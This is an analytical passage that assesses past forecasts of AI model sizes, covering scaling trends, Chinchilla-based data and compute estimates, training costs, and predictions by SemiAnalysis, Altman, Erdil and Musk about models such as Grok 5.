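These forecasts were too high mainly because they assumed that the growth of the two years from ELMo to Turing-NLG would continue. GPT-3's tenfold increase in size added to the error, but even without it, the models on Nvidia's slide doubled in size every 3.2 months, a trend that would reach 100 trillion parameters in mid-2023. In 2018, developers were training models that fitted on a single chip, and they could make them much larger by using more chips and spending more money. Each further increase was far more expensive. From GPT-3 to PaLM, the record parameter count for dense models doubled about every 14 months, and at that rate it would reach 100 trillion around the beginning of 2031.

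The forecasts also said nothing about training data. Suppose a developer had trained a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3. This would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of the estimate for Grok 4. By the Chinchilla formula, as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it, the loss would be about 1.956:

- 1.817 that no model can remove;
- 0.007 from the limited number of parameters;
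- 0.132 from the limited amount of text.

A model with about 100 billion parameters could reach the same loss as the larger model after training on 1.9 trillion tokens, using less than a hundredth of the compute. The formula is unreliable for models trained on as few tokens per parameter as the larger one. However, the runs that fitted it worst had higher losses than it predicted, so the larger model might well do worse than the formula predicts.

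In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published estimates of the data needed to train very large models. By their training-curve method, a compute-optimal dense model with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The token count is nearly five times the largest published in 2026, and the compute is about 26 times the estimate for Grok 4. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 100-trillion-parameter model would need 2,000 trillion tokens, almost seven times the estimated stock of public text written by people.

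The cost of training would rise even faster than the amount of data. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, published before GPT-4's release, estimated that training a dense trillion-parameter model would cost about $300 million and take 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs about three months. If training tokens increase in proportion to parameters, a hundred-trillion-parameter model would take 10,000 times as much compute and cost about $3 trillion at the same prices. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of its weights would fill the memory of 2,500 80 GB GPUs.

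A sparse model avoids much of this cost, and Huang and Feldman did not say whether they meant a sparse or a dense model. Even so, the largest open sparse model has only about 1/36 of 100 trillion parameters.

### Forecasts that growth would slow

SemiAnalysis argued that dense models were close to a practical limit and that GPT-4 would get past it. It did not consider a trillion dense parameters impossible, since the largest technology companies could have afforded the hardware. The claim about dense models has held up well, as no developer has published a fully trained dense model larger than PaLM in the almost four years since then. The claim about GPT-4 fits the leaked description of the model as a mixture of experts, but SemiAnalysis also published the most detailed version of that leak, so the leak is not independent confirmation.

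Altman said in April 2023, as Meyer reported, that the era of giant models was ending. He was right about dense models, but his forecast did not hold for long for total parameters. The largest open model grew about ninefold between March 2024 and July 2026, and GPT-5.5 is probably larger than GPT-4o. Altman gave no date or number and, as head of OpenAI, had some control over the outcome, so he deserves less credit than an outsider who made the same prediction.

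### Erdil's two probabilities

In December 2024, Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60 percent chance that the largest leading models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

He expected models to grow again because the switch to the Chinchilla rule was a one-time change and demand was unlikely to jump again as quickly as it had after GPT-4. He also expected better hardware to make larger models affordable.

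Erdil's 80 percent forecast is probably right, but it can't be confirmed. Erdil used "next generation" to mean models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, whose sizes are secret. Li's July 2026 estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are all above GPT-4's leaked size. Their error ranges extend far below that size, but the same method also puts GPT-4 well below its leaked size, so comparing the models' estimates with GPT-4's favours the forecast. Musk's statements about Grok 4 also support it. The main evidence against it is SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, which Erdil thought was much smaller than GPT-4.

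The other forecast cannot be scored until about the middle of 2028. If the largest leading models of mid-2025 had 2 to 3 trillion parameters, a model with 20 to 30 trillion would have to appear by then to prove the forecast wrong. Musk's planned 10-trillion-parameter model would be too small. Open models, however, would grow nearly 16-fold over three years at a rate of about 2.5 times a year. Erdil's 60 percent therefore still looks reasonable, and it was sensible not to go much higher.

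Erdil also estimated that hardware available in 2024 could run a version of GPT-4 enlarged to about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second, for $3,000 per million output tokens. A single user's output would then cost $108 to $216 an hour, close to the price of hiring a person. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. He called this speculative, but every leading model with a published or estimated size is still below 10 trillion.

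### Grok 5 and the 10-trillion-parameter run

Elon Musk's forecasts are about models his own company is building. He announced the 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 at an investment conference in November 2025 and said it would be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. 凤凰网 adds that he gave it about a 10 percent chance of achieving artificial general intelligence. After revealing the 10-trillion-parameter run in April 2026, he didn't say which of the two models would become Grok 5.

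Grok 5 had not been released by early December 2026. R&D World reports that its developer originally planned to launch it by the end of 2025, then aimed for the first quarter of 2026. The company released the smaller Grok 4.5 in July instead, and Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). In a June post quoted in IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), Musk promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year.

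On 10 November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should beat Opus 5.5 and might be ready in two or three months (January or February 2027). According to 凤凰网, his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models, which may explain part of the delay.

The sizes themselves are plausible. If a 10-trillion-parameter model were as sparse as Kimi K3, it would use about 370 billion parameters per token. Pre-training it on 45 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. A compute-optimal dense model of the same size would need more than a hundred times as much. At half a byte per parameter, the sparse model's weights would take up 5 TB and fit in the memory of a single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs.

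It is less certain that a model this large would be worth the cost. 凤凰网 points to GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released shortly before the article appeared. The model has 750 billion parameters but runs some of its layers repeatedly, and it reportedly performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.
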